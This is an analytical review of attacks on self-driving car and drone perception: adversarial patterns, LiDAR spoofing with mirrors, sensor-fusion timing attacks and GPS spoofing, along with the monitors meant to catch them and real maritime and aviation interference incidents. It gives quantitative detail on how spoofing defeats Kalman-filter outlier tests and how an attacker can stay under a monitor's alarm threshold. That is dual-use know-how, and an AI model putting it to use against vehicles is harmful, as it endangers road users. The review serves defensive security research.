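The strongest evidence against consistency monitors comes from drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by holding the box that its tracking software draws around the person at a constant size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a patterned umbrella to make the software report a box that is too small. The drone reacts as if the person were moving away and flies closer, until someone can catch it or it crashes.

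The team then made a version of the attack that also keeps the boxes looking like those of a person. They tested it against PercepGuard's published network and against their own reconstruction of VOGUES, using recorded videos and four trackers. The average alarm rates were:

| Monitor | No umbrella | Plain umbrella | Ordinary attack | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard-style | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
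| VOGUES-style | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The PercepGuard-style check almost never detected the consistent attack. The VOGUES-style check raised an alarm about half the time, but even more often for a harmless umbrella. If an operator loosened it enough to accept ordinary umbrellas, it would probably accept most of the attacks too. Depending on the tracker and the monitor, making the attack consistent reduced its effectiveness by at most about 10 percentage points, and in some cases increased it.

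The 2.8% does not directly apply to a car that the detector labels as a person. The drone's target was a person, so the label was correct and only the size of the box was false. PercepGuard looks for a mismatch between label and movement, and there was hardly any in the drone test. PercepGuard also had no data on the drone's own speed.

Speed data probably would not have protected the drone. If the drone moves forward and the box stays the same size, the person must be moving away, which people often do. For a car ahead travelling at 30 mph, by contrast, the speed data contradict the label "person" however smoothly the boxes change. Xie and colleagues also tested VisionGuard, which monitors a vehicle's own motion for unusual changes, and it missed the attack on the drone in a simulated flight at every setting they tried.

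The drone result is more relevant to attacks on cars that leave the label correct. If a pattern made the car ahead seem slightly farther away than it is, the label would still be "car" and the apparent motion would be that of a car pulling away. A PercepGuard-style check would find no mismatch, even if it had the correct speed of the following car. Detecting the error would require a separate distance measurement, for example from LiDAR or radar.

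## Cameras and LiDAR checking each other

A LiDAR can supply the separate distance measurement that a PercepGuard-style monitor lacks. It sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times their return. If a pulse comes back after a time Δt, the surface that reflected it is at a distance of

d = c·Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has met something 30 metres away. By sweeping its beams across the surroundings, the sensor builds a point cloud, a list of positions in three dimensions with the brightness of each return.

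A camera records colour and texture in detail and gives an object's direction precisely, but software has to infer the distance. Cameras and LiDAR therefore fail in different ways. A printed pattern that hides a car from a camera-based detector leaves the car's shape unchanged, so the LiDAR should still register it. But a LiDAR cannot tell whether a traffic light is red or green, and it is little help against the attacks on traffic lights and speed-limit signs.

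### Where the data come together

*Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts fusion methods by the stage at which they combine the sensors' data. In early fusion, one model receives the raw data from both sensors. In deep fusion, separate networks turn each sensor's data into features (intermediate numerical descriptions), and another network combines them. In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the software compares the finished detections. Some systems instead work in stages, using a box found in the camera image to select which LiDAR points to examine.

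Late fusion has the simplest consistency check. As Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe it in their survey *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, the software projects the LiDAR's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and calculates

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If it exceeds a threshold, the software treats the two detections as the same object. Two boxes of equal size, each 100 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 20 pixels, share 80 pixels of width and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67.

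Late fusion is modular and needs less computing power, but it discards evidence early. A faint shape in the image and a handful of LiDAR points may each be too weak for that sensor's own detector, even though together they would have revealed a pedestrian. Early fusion keeps both, but it needs more computation and very precise alignment between the sensors.

### Either sensor, or both

When the sensors disagree, the fusion rule determines which attacks succeed. Suppose a camera attack hides an object 80% of the time, and the LiDAR, which is not under attack, misses it 5% of the time. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses the object only when both sensors do:

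0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

If both sensors must agree, it misses the object unless both detect it:

1 − 0.20 × 0.95 = 81%

For a faked object, the two rules change places. Suppose the attack makes the camera report the object 80% of the time, and the LiDAR has a false detection in the same place 1% of the time:

| Attack on the camera | Success if either sensor suffices | Success if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
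| Hides a real object | 4% | 81% |
| Fakes an object | 80% | 0.8% |

Neither rule resists both attacks. There is a good case for letting either sensor trigger braking, since a missed obstacle usually does more harm than a needless stop. However, this causes more false alarms in ordinary driving. If each sensor independently makes a false detection 1% of the time, a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle will have a false alarm almost 2% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a car that requires both.

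These figures assume that the two sensors' errors are independent. If they are not, the 4% can rise to at most 5%, because the two sensors cannot both miss an object more often than the LiDAR alone misses one. The 81% can only vary between 80% and 85%.

An attack that also raises the LiDAR's error rate is more dangerous. If each sensor misses the object 80% of the time, a car that accepts a detection from either sensor misses it 64% of the time if their errors are independent, and 80% of the time if both fail under the same circumstances.

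In early and deep fusion, the model learns during training how much weight to give each sensor, so neither rule holds exactly. If it relies almost entirely on the LiDAR, a camera attack changes little and a LiDAR attack has nearly its full effect.

### The attacks of 2021 and 2022

Cao and colleagues attacked both sensors with a single object in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). Khan and Hasan, in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), cite the study as an example of research on physical objects, such as 3D-printed ones, that interfere with several sensors at once. An object's shape affects both its camera image and its LiDAR returns, so one design can cause matching errors in both. This is a common-cause failure, and accepting a detection from either sensor does not help if neither detects the object.

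Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) needed to deceive only the LiDAR. They added false LiDAR data that agreed with what the camera saw, in what they called a frustum attack. A frustum is a pyramid with its tip cut off, which is the shape of the space that a box in a camera image covers. The camera gives the object's direction but leaves its distance open. An object of width w at distance z appears in the image with a width of

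f·w / z

where f is a constant of the camera. A false object at the wrong distance can therefore still overlap the camera's box.

The IoU threshold determines how far the false position can be from the real one. If the real and false cars are the same size and in the same direction from the camera, the smaller box's height and width are those of the larger box multiplied by the ratio of the nearer distance to the farther one, so the IoU is the square of that ratio. With a threshold of 0.5, the ratio can be as low as 0.71. The check would accept a false position between about 14 and 28 metres away for a real car at 20 metres, and between about 42 and 85 metres away for one at 60 metres.

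Power Systems Design's press account of the study, *Industry-standard dual-camera LIDAR sensors on self-driving cars can be deceived* (2022), likewise reports that a popular protection for LiDAR works only at short distances. The attacked car may misjudge another car's position until only a sudden, drastic correction can avoid hitting it. *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems* (Butcher, 2022) reports that the attack could, without being detected, make objects seem nearer or farther away.

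The Duke University researchers suggested adding three-dimensional camera vision or sharing data between nearby cars. A pair of cameras can estimate distance from the difference between their views, which would help check the distance that a single camera leaves uncertain. But these estimates also become less accurate for faraway objects, where the check most needs support. Data sharing adds a new point of attack, as the false LiDAR data in collaborative perception showed.

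### Protections inside the LiDAR

An attacker who sends false pulses into a LiDAR has to time them precisely, because an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. Zhang and colleagues name three protections emerging in LiDAR hardware: rejecting abnormal returns, checking their timing, and encoding the pulses cryptographically so that the sensor can recognise its own. For example, if a sensor unpredictably varied the timing of each pulse by up to a microsecond, false returns timed for a fixed schedule would scatter over 150 metres instead of forming the back of a car.

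Such protections work against false light pulses but may do less against electromagnetic interference, which acts on the sensor's electronics. Zhang and colleagues cite one such attack that could alter the point cloud or switch the LiDAR off.

Software can also compare each scan with earlier ones. In *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems*, Cho and colleagues look for clusters of points that earlier scans do not explain. When the fakes were made of many points, their method detected 97.2% of fake cars and 95.2% of fake pedestrians, with a false-positive rate of 4.5% for the pedestrians. When the fakes were made of only a few points, it detected 85.4%, and the false-positive rate rose to 9.3%. If the 4.5% applies to each scan, a LiDAR that scans ten times a second would produce about 27 false alarms a minute.

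The method mostly failed when the fake object was close to a real one. Cho and colleagues consider this harmless because the car has to avoid the real object anyway. That is reasonable for a phantom beside a parked car, but less reassuring for an attack like Hallyburton's, which makes a real car seem nearer or farther away than it is.

### Mirrors on a real road

None of the three hardware protections should stop a mirror, because the pulse that comes back from one is the LiDAR's own. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary glass mirrors that cost about $60 in all. A mirror can send the laser light away from the sensor, so that a real object behind it leaves no points. It can also send the light to some other object and back. The LiDAR assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it measures

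distance = (LiDAR to mirror) + (mirror to object)

and puts the object behind the mirror. If the mirror is 8 metres away and reflects a wall 5 metres from it, a phantom surface appears 13 metres away, on the far side of the mirror.

Yahia and colleagues tested this outdoors with a commercial LiDAR on the roof of a test vehicle. In further road experiments with the vehicle running Autoware, the false points corrupted its map of free space, produced false detections and triggered emergency braking. This is much stronger evidence than a false detection in a recorded scan, because the error passed through planning and control on a physical vehicle. The team also built a version in the CARLA simulator to try other arrangements safely.

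One defense they discuss is combining several sensors, but a camera may not reveal that an object is only a reflection. A mirror reflects visible light in the same way as infrared light, so a camera that also has a view into the mirror sees the object in the same false position. A camera-based detector might recognise the mirror's frame or detect something wrong with the scene, but it might also confirm the phantom. They also discuss using a thermal camera, which has a better chance of exposing the phantom because ordinary glass largely blocks the longer wavelengths that it uses.

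### Coordinated deception in simulation

Khan and Hasan studied an attacker who fakes the same object in both sensors, using projected infrared light for the camera and false signals for the LiDAR. They simulated the attack without building the equipment, by editing a car or a pedestrian into both the image and the point cloud of 400 scenes from KITTI, a public dataset of drives recorded in Germany. The fake objects were placed 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. The detector reported the car in 176 of 200 scenes and the pedestrian in 166 of 200, an overall success rate of 85.5%.

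The result is weak evidence about cross-checking, because Khan and Hasan give no success rate for faking the object in only one sensor. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the false image contributed anything. Their detector was a version of PointPillars, which they describe as an early-fusion system. But the survey they wrote with Islam also lists PointPillars among the detectors that use only LiDAR data. If the camera image played no part, the 85.5% shows only that a LiDAR detector recognises realistic LiDAR points.

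Each scene was also a single moment, so the object did not have to pass tracking checks over several frames. On a road, the attacker would have to keep both fakes aligned while the victim moved, and get both into the same fusion cycle. Most car cameras have filters that block much of the infrared light, and sunlight would weaken the projection further. Khan and Hasan acknowledge that the simulation leaves out these obstacles.

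The wider evidence is also thin. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published from 2019 to 2025. Only seven covered attacks on fusion, and two of those concerned the software that locates the vehicle. Several of the seven deceived just one sensor. Sixteen studies proposed defenses that rely on several sensors, often without showing that the proposed fusion would stop the attack in question. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests.

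Adding a third sensor does not guarantee protection. The survey cites work by Zhu and colleagues (2024) in which physical objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

### Genuine data from the wrong moment

Every form of fusion assumes that the image and the scan show the same moment. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) describes how one vehicle synchronizes them. Its LiDARs rotate ten times a second, and each camera starts its image when the laser beams reach the end of that camera's field of view. But heavy computing loads and network traffic can delay the data even without an attacker.

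A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds and 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the software knows how old a scan is, it can correct for most of this movement. An attack that hides the delay prevents this correction, even though every image and scan is genuine.

Finkenzeller and colleagues tested four fusion systems on four short KITTI scenes, delaying either the camera or the LiDAR data. They measured the share of vehicles that each system found. Averaged over the four scenes, a delay of 0.2 seconds had these effects:

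| System | Type of fusion | No delay | Camera delayed | LiDAR delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Late | 92% | 9% | 8% |
| Frustum ConvNet | Multi-stage | 76% | 11% | 12% |
| EPNet | Deep | 94% | 87% | 10% |
| VirConv-L | Early | 90% | 86% | 82% |

CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet missed most vehicles even when only the camera data were late and the LiDAR data were correct. They behaved like a system that requires both sensors to agree, in which one wrong sensor is enough to hide an object. EPNet behaved like a system that relies on the LiDAR.

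The LiDAR figures exaggerate the danger somewhat. A detection counted only if the IoU of its three-dimensional box with the true box exceeded 0.5. For a car 4 metres long that appears s metres too far forward or back, the IoU is

(4 − s) / (4 + s)

which falls to 0.5 when s is about 1.3 metres. At 50 km/h, a perfect detection of a parked car from a scan 0.2 seconds old would be 2.8 metres off and count as a miss. The planner would still have an obstacle to brake for, though in the wrong place.

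Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that early fusion is more robust because the model can use all the raw data. However, they tested only one early-fusion system, VirConv-L, and one of its results is hard to explain. On the motorway, it still found 66% of vehicles with LiDAR data 1.6 seconds old, compared with 87% without a delay. The test car travels about 44 metres in that time at 100 km/h. The system must have had accurate distances from another source, and an ordinary image does not contain them. Its camera input may have included distances calculated using current LiDAR data, in which case the test did not fully delay the LiDAR.

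*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for MVXNet, which it also calls an early-fusion system. Delaying the LiDAR by one frame, a tenth of a second, cut MVXNet's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100. This score penalises both missed and false detections. Delaying the camera had almost no effect.

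The contradiction may be partly due to inconsistent labels. MVXNet combines LiDAR data with image features, which is closer to what Finkenzeller and colleagues call deep fusion, and it behaves much like EPNet, their example of deep fusion. So the label "early fusion" is a poor guide to how a particular system will respond.

Shahriar and colleagues also tested BEVFusion, a detector that they report is widely used in driving software, including Autoware. Its score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 when the LiDAR was one frame late, and to 9.6 when the camera and LiDAR were both one frame late. In the second case the image and the scan matched, so comparing them could not have revealed the delay. Detecting it requires an outside reference, such as a trustworthy clock.

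Finkenzeller and colleagues suggest protecting the LiDAR first, but a tracker that Shahriar and colleagues tested depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered the tracker's accuracy score by 73%. Delaying both sensors by five frames lowered it by only 1.4%, because events stayed in order and the two sensors still matched. Random delays on both sensors disturbed that order and lowered the score by 60.5%.

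### From a late scan to a collision

An attack on timing requires access to the vehicle's internal network, whereas an attack with a mirror or a printed pattern does not. Shahriar and colleagues reproduced such a network with four small computers, two of which replayed recorded camera and LiDAR data. One computer that had no part in perception disturbed the clock that all four shared, which made the fusion software combine data from different moments. The test used physical network hardware but no vehicle.

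They then ran Autoware in a simulator and replaced current LiDAR scans with older ones that carried new timestamps. In one case the car failed to register an oncoming truck and collided with it head-on at a junction. In another it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed.

These cases show that old data can cause an accident, but they do not show a camera and a LiDAR failing to check each other, because the simulated car's only camera was for traffic lights. The car had three LiDARs, but the attacker replaced the data from all of them, so the redundancy did not help. Shahriar and colleagues also describe single cases and give no success rate, so the likelihood of a collision is unknown.

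### Checking the time

Fusion software commonly pairs an image with a scan if their timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance, which was 0.1 seconds in the network test. It compares only the timestamps, so a false timestamp can make an old scan look current. A stricter tolerance would not help, because the attacker can make the timestamps match as closely as necessary.

Some defenses make the timestamps harder to falsify. Finkenzeller and colleagues recommend authenticating clock-synchronisation messages and checking them for deliberate delays. Shahriar and colleagues add cryptographic signatures, sequence numbers that can only increase, and several independent time sources. These measures would stop an intruder elsewhere on the network from passing off an old scan as new. If the intruder controls the sensor's own computer, a signature helps only if separate hardware supplies and signs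 the time.

The other approach is to test whether the image and scan data themselves show the same moment. Shahriar and colleagues trained a monitor on normal pairs of images and scans to recognise unusual mismatches over three consecutive messages. They measured how often it rated an attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 50%. The monitor scored 97% on KITTI and 99% on nuScenes for constant delays. For random delays it scored 92% and 88%, because some of the altered pairs still matched well by chance.

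These scores do not give a false-alarm rate. At ten pairs a second, even a 1% rate would mean six false alarms a minute. The normal training data also came from the same collection as the test data, and Shahriar and colleagues warn that such a monitor may not generalise to unfamiliar driving conditions or adaptive attacks. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes another monitor, AION, which finds the best match between the two streams over time and raises its score when one lags behind the other.

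Finkenzeller and colleagues also suggest comparing the vehicle's speed as derived from different sensors. This would catch some delays but not others. If the car accelerates or brakes at a rate a, a scan that is Δt seconds old gives a speed that is wrong by

a·Δt

During hard braking at 6 m/s², a delay of 0.2 seconds produces a speed difference of 1.2 m/s, which a monitor could probably detect. At a constant speed, the difference is zero, so the check doesn't detect the delay.

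When a monitor raises an alarm, Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the car slow down and leave more space. Slowing down is particularly useful against a timing attack because it reduces the position error. A delay of 0.2 seconds misplaces a parked car by about half a metre at 10 km/h, compared with 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. However, an oncoming truck travelling at 50 km/h would still be 2.8 metres closer than the old scan shows, even if the car had stopped.

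## GPS spoofing against a localiser that fuses several sensors

Delayed or altered sensor data can make a car misjudge where other objects are. GPS spoofing makes it misjudge its own position. The attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that are stronger than the genuine ones. Once the receiver locks onto them, it calculates whatever position the attacker has chosen, because civilian GPS signals carry no signature that would expose a counterfeit. Jamming is cruder and only drowns the signals in noise. As the RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* explains, a jammed receiver gives no position, while a spoofed one gives a false position that looks genuine. (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation, and GPS is the American system.)

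### Three sources for one position

A self-driving car has to know its position to within centimetres to stay in its lane. In Baidu's Apollo, as of 2020, GPS supplied a position once a second, and matching LiDAR scans to a stored map supplied one five times a second. The inertial measurement unit reported 200 times a second, and a Kalman filter used its readings to predict the car's movement between position fixes. Each source makes up for weaknesses in the others. Reflected signals disturb GPS, rain and fog degrade LiDAR matching, and a position calculated from motion sensors alone drifts. Together, the three kept Apollo's position error to about 5 centimetres.

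*Drift with Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) tested many researchers' expectation that such a combination would defeat GPS spoofing, concentrating on sideways errors. Apollo steers to keep its estimated position in the middle of the lane, so if the estimate shifts a metre to the right, the car moves a metre to the left. On a local road, an error of 0.9 metres takes the car off the road and 2.4 metres puts it in the opposite lane. On a motorway, the distances are 1.9 and 2.9 metres.

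The team first searched for the false GPS readings that would move the position estimate furthest in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California. In 71% of stretches, even these readings moved it by less than 50 centimetres. The filter's outlier test limited the first false reading to a shift of about 6 centimetres, and five LiDAR fixes then pulled the estimate back before the next GPS reading. On an artificial recording without sensor noise, the estimate never moved by more than 7.6 centimetres.

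But in 14% of stretches from the real drive, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially, much as it did when the team removed the LiDAR fixes. The filter had begun to reject the LiDAR as an outlier, so the false GPS controlled the position estimate. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

### How the filter comes to reject an honest sensor

The outlier test is the usual residual test, which accepts a measurement if r² / (P + R) is at most 3.841. Suppose the filter has been unsure of its position for a while and P, the variance of its prediction, is 0.25 square metres, a typical error of half a metre. A false GPS reading arrives with a variance R of 0.01. Then

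largest residual that passes = √(3.841 × 0.26) ≈ 1.0 m

share of the residual absorbed = 0.25 / 0.26 ≈ 96%

A single reading that passes the test can therefore move the estimate by 96 centimetres, which is enough to take the car off a local road. When P is also 0.01, such a reading can move it by 14 centimetres.

Accepting the false reading also makes the filter more confident. P falls to about 0.0096, as if the estimate were now accurate to 10 centimetres. A correct LiDAR fix with an R of 0.01 lies 0.96 metres from this estimate, so the test gives

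0.96² / (0.0096 + 0.01) ≈ 47

This is twelve times the threshold, so the filter discards the fix. A less certain LiDAR fix, with an R of 1, would pass the test, but the filter would give it a weight of about 1% and move the estimate back by only a centimetre.

P grows again as the car moves, because every prediction adds some uncertainty. But the first LiDAR fix would not pass until P had climbed back to about 0.23, and the next false GPS reading arrives within a second and lowers P again.

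The Sunnyvale drive fits this explanation. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter was very uncertain at the start, and about 12 times as high when the LiDAR matching reported high uncertainty. These ratios are rough, because the stretches overlap and all come from one short drive. Ordinary sensor noise and matching errors cause the periods of low confidence, which is why the noise-free recording had none. Testing this localiser only on clean simulated data would therefore have made it look safe.

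### A limit on each step, but not on the sum

An outlier threshold limits how far an undetected attacker can move the estimate in one step. Whether it also limits the total depends on the other sensors. Suppose each false reading adds an amount s to the error, and the honest sensors remove a fraction c of the error before the next one arrives. The error then grows until the two balance:

largest error = s / c

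With s at 6 centimetres and c at two thirds, the error never exceeds 9 centimetres. If low confidence reduces c to 5%, the error can reach 1.2 metres. If the filter rejects the uncompromised sensors completely, c is zero and the error grows without limit. At 6 centimetres a second, it would pass 0.9 metres after 15 seconds, even though every false reading had passed the test.

This simple model probably understates the danger in a real take-over, because s can grow too. Like a tracker, the filter also estimates velocity, and a run of errors in one direction can make that estimate wrong.

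One remedy is to add up small discrepancies instead of judging each one separately. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a monitor that does this with satellite and inertial data and can detect a drift of centimetres within a minute. But the paper warns that a skilled spoofer can evade such monitors by keeping the false path consistent with the vehicle's real motion and the road network, which leaves little or no discrepancy to add up.

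### Waiting for a period of low confidence

Someone following the car cannot see how confident its filter is. Shen and colleagues therefore designed an attack that applies a small error, waits until the car visibly drifts, and only then enlarges the error. They compared it with simpler attacks on the Sunnyvale recording, allowing each one two minutes:

| Attack | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
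|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Small constant error only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing error from the start | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Small error, enlarged once the car drifts | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The attack succeeded so often because the attacker could wait for a vulnerable stretch. Even the best possible attack fails in most ten-second stretches, but a two-minute drive is likely to contain at least one where it works.

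Across six recordings, the attack took the car off the road in at least 97% of trials and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3%, needing less than 35 seconds on average. These rates assume the best attack settings for each recording, which the team found by trying many combinations on that same recording. The best settings differed every time. When the team instead chose settings using other drives by the same vehicle, which is a better guide to an attack on an unfamiliar road, the average rates were 84.2% and 80.7%.

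Five of the six recordings lacked the map that LiDAR matching needs, so the team assumed a LiDAR that always gave the true position with typical uncertainty. They argue that this made the attack harder. But they also assumed that the attacker can measure the victim's position almost as precisely as a self-driving car measures its own. When the attacker's measurements were three times as inaccurate as expected, the success rates on the Sunnyvale recording fell to 84.3% and 74.2%.

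The team did not transmit a counterfeit signal or drive a real car under attack. When they let Apollo's steering respond to the false position, the rates hardly changed (97.0% and 93.9%). In a simulator running all of Apollo, the car hit a road barrier or a traffic sign. The team also attacked two other localisers, but these were wrong by more than a metre even without an attack, and random errors usually defeated them. The evidence on localisers good enough for the road therefore comes only from Apollo, because other companies had not published theirs.

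### Errors that other modules inherit

Apollo sends the estimated position to its perception, planning and control modules. Under the rules that Zhang and colleagues use to trace attacks, a later error has the same properties as the error that caused it unless something in between changes them. Sensor fusion should change them, but during a take-over the false GPS data dominates the fusion, so the later modules receive one position that appears to be supported by several sensors.

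A false position can also weaken other checks. The test car in Karlsruhe compared detected traffic lights with their expected locations on a map. If its estimated position were 2 metres off, every expected location would be off too, and the check might reject a genuine light or match it to the wrong lane.

How much position error a vehicle can tolerate depends on how it navigates. Zhang and colleagues note that drones and ground robots often get their overall position from satellites and avoid obstacles with local sensors, while self-driving cars need lane-level accuracy. An error of one metre hardly matters to a drone over a field, but it can put a car into oncoming traffic.

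### Checking the position against the lane

Painted lane markings give a car a reference that false GPS cannot move. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used them in a monitor called LD³. It compares two values for the car's distance from the centre of its lane, one from the localiser and a map and the other from a camera that detects the lane lines. If r is the difference between them in metres, the monitor keeps a running score:

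new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + |r| − 0.6)

A score above 0.1 triggers an alarm. In normal driving, the difference stayed below 0.6 metres, so the score remained at zero. A difference of 0.65 metres adds 0.05 at each check, so it triggers the alarm at the third check, after a fraction of a second.

A difference of half a metre would never trigger LD³, however long it lasted. But LD³ limits the total error, unlike the filter's own test, because false GPS readings can shift the filter's prediction but cannot move the lane markings.

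Without the LD³ monitor, the GPS attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on recorded drives. LD³ detected all 562 attacks and raised no false alarms. The team had chosen the alarm settings using the same recordings, so LD³ may perform worse elsewhere. On a separate night drive of about 25 kilometres, it detected all 98 simulated attacks and raised no false alarms in 98 normal segments. However, a monitor that raises false alarms in 3% of normal segments would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none in 98, and it would stop the car needlessly about every 8 kilometres.

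A monitor designed for drones and small robots, which predicts the vehicle's position from a model of its dynamics, did little better than guessing. On one winding route, its predictions were off by about 1.1 metres after one second. That error may be acceptable for detecting a drone tens of metres off course, but a smaller deviation is enough for an attack on a narrow road.

An attacker who knows about LD³ could create an error of up to 0.7 metres without triggering an alarm, about enough for the car to touch a lane line. If the lane detector were wrong in the same direction, the limit would rise to 0.99 metres for an average detection error and 1.29 metres for a very rare one. Both are below the attacker's goal of 1.3 metres on these local roads, so the team considers the attack to have failed. Both would still take the car off a narrower road, for which the 2020 study's figure is 0.9 metres.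 To exploit a detection error, an attacker would have to know when it was about to happen and control the localiser's output almost instantly, abilities the team calls very unrealistic.

Detecting the attack did not always stop it. On one motorway recording, the attack still succeeded in more than 75% of cases when the car braked but kept steering by the false position. At 27 metres a second, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs almost 7 seconds and about 90 metres to stop, and the false position can keep drifting throughout. LD³ therefore steers by a mixture of the localiser and the lane detector while it brakes. It gives less weight to whichever reports the larger deviations from the lane's centre, in case the attacker has targeted the lane detector instead. With this method, every car stopped within its lane, although four strayed over a lane line first.

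The team also tested the response on a car-sized vehicle in a parking lot, at 2 and 4 metres a second. Without LD³, the vehicle drifted more than 2 metres from the centre of its lane and they had to stop it by remote control. With LD³, it stopped within about 10 centimetres of the centre. But the researchers inserted the false position in software and took the lane lines from a map instead of a camera, so the test provides little evidence about detection on a real road.

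LD³ switches off where there are no lane markings, such as at junctions. Attackers cannot easily exploit these gaps, because take-overs depend on noise that nobody outside the car can predict. Only 15 of the 1,813 attacks analysed reached their goal in such places. Stopping in the lane is also a poor safe state on a motorway, and an attacker who only wants to stop the car there still succeeds.

In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) also compare a camera's view of the lane with the map. Once they detect an attack, they recover the car's position by estimating it from several other sources. They tested this in the CARLA simulator and on public recordings. Slow drift remains a research problem. According to *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), there is still room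 for better ways to represent an inconsistency that builds up gradually.

### False positions at sea

A false GPS position can spread through a ship's instruments before the crew checks it by looking out of the window. *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*, published by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, describes a 2022 incident in which one of a ship's three GPS units began to give wrong positions. These appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's position to others nearby. The cause was a fault, probably in an antenna, and not an attack.

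The ship came within 200 metres of Bond Reef, which ships normally pass at about 1,500 metres. The first effective warning came from a navigation light on the reef, which used no satellite data. The pilot noticed that it was showing red, the colour that warns ships outside the safe channel. An electronic alert followed, and the pilot turned the ship away. Investigators found that the pilot and the bridge team had relied on GPS alone to monitor the ship's progress. Three GPS units are enough for a vote, but the false position still reached all the displays.

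When GPS interference is deliberate, AIS can spread the resulting position error to other ships. During the Iran war in March 2026, spoofing made ships in the Strait of Hormuz appear to move in circles even when they were stationary. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) notes that an experienced crew might get a single ship through by visual cues, but this is much harder when AIS transmits the false positions of many ships to everyone else's charts. Even a ship with a working GPS receiver then sees other ships in the wrong places.

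Attackers have also used AIS directly, placing fake ships near a vessel's course to make it turn or change speed, according to guidance for the strait from the shipping association BIMCO. BIMCO advises crews to prioritise visual and radar observations. Radar can expose a ship that exists only in AIS messages because nothing is there to return an echo.

Interference has coincided with several accidents, but the evidence that it caused them is weak. On 17 June 2025, the oil tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire off the United Arab Emirates. The day before, a British maritime security agency had warned of increased interference in the region, and Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported interference with Front Eagle's AIS. But Frontline, which owns Front Eagle, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational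 Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the UAE's energy ministry, citing preliminary information, blamed a misjudgement by one of the ships and drew no link to the interference.

Such a collision can have ordinary causes. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* notes that two ships sometimes collide because both change course to avoid each other, and that lights are hard to interpret at night. It also argues that missing or false GPS data would in any case have added to the crews' workload, which is plausible but makes interference at most a contributing factor.

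The case for spoofing is stronger for the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that the tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had given the crew false positions. This was the company's analysis of tracking data, not an official investigation. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* says that several independent analyses also suggested deliberate interference, but that the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed it.

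The same article mentions other ships in the region whose reported positions jumped by as much as 6,300 kilometres. An alert crew or a simple outlier test should reject such a jump immediately. A reported position that drifts a few hundred metres towards a shoal is much more dangerous.

Most interference at sea does not end in an accident. GPS World's *RIN report* describes a study by Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation that surveyed more than 300 captains and 100 experts. According to the RNT Foundation's summary, interference affects hundreds of ships a day, while news media linked at least two collisions and groundings to it in 2025. Either crews and other instruments catch nearly all the errors that matter, or most errors occur in open water, where a false position does little immediate harm.

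GPS interference also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes seven ships that made radio calls during GPS interference as they approached the Port of Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026.

### A crash during military jamming

Interference is also common in the air. FlightSafety, a pilot-training company, cites a US Federal Aviation Administration figure of about 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Boeing uses to log the symptoms of interference and where they occur.

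In the most serious recent case, a Beech C90 air ambulance crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) gives a possible reason for the jamming. Some tests at the military range there use spoofed signals, and the army surrounds the range with jammers so that these signals do not mislead civilian aircraft. Jamming leaves a crew with no GPS position, which they should notice, instead of a false one they might trust.

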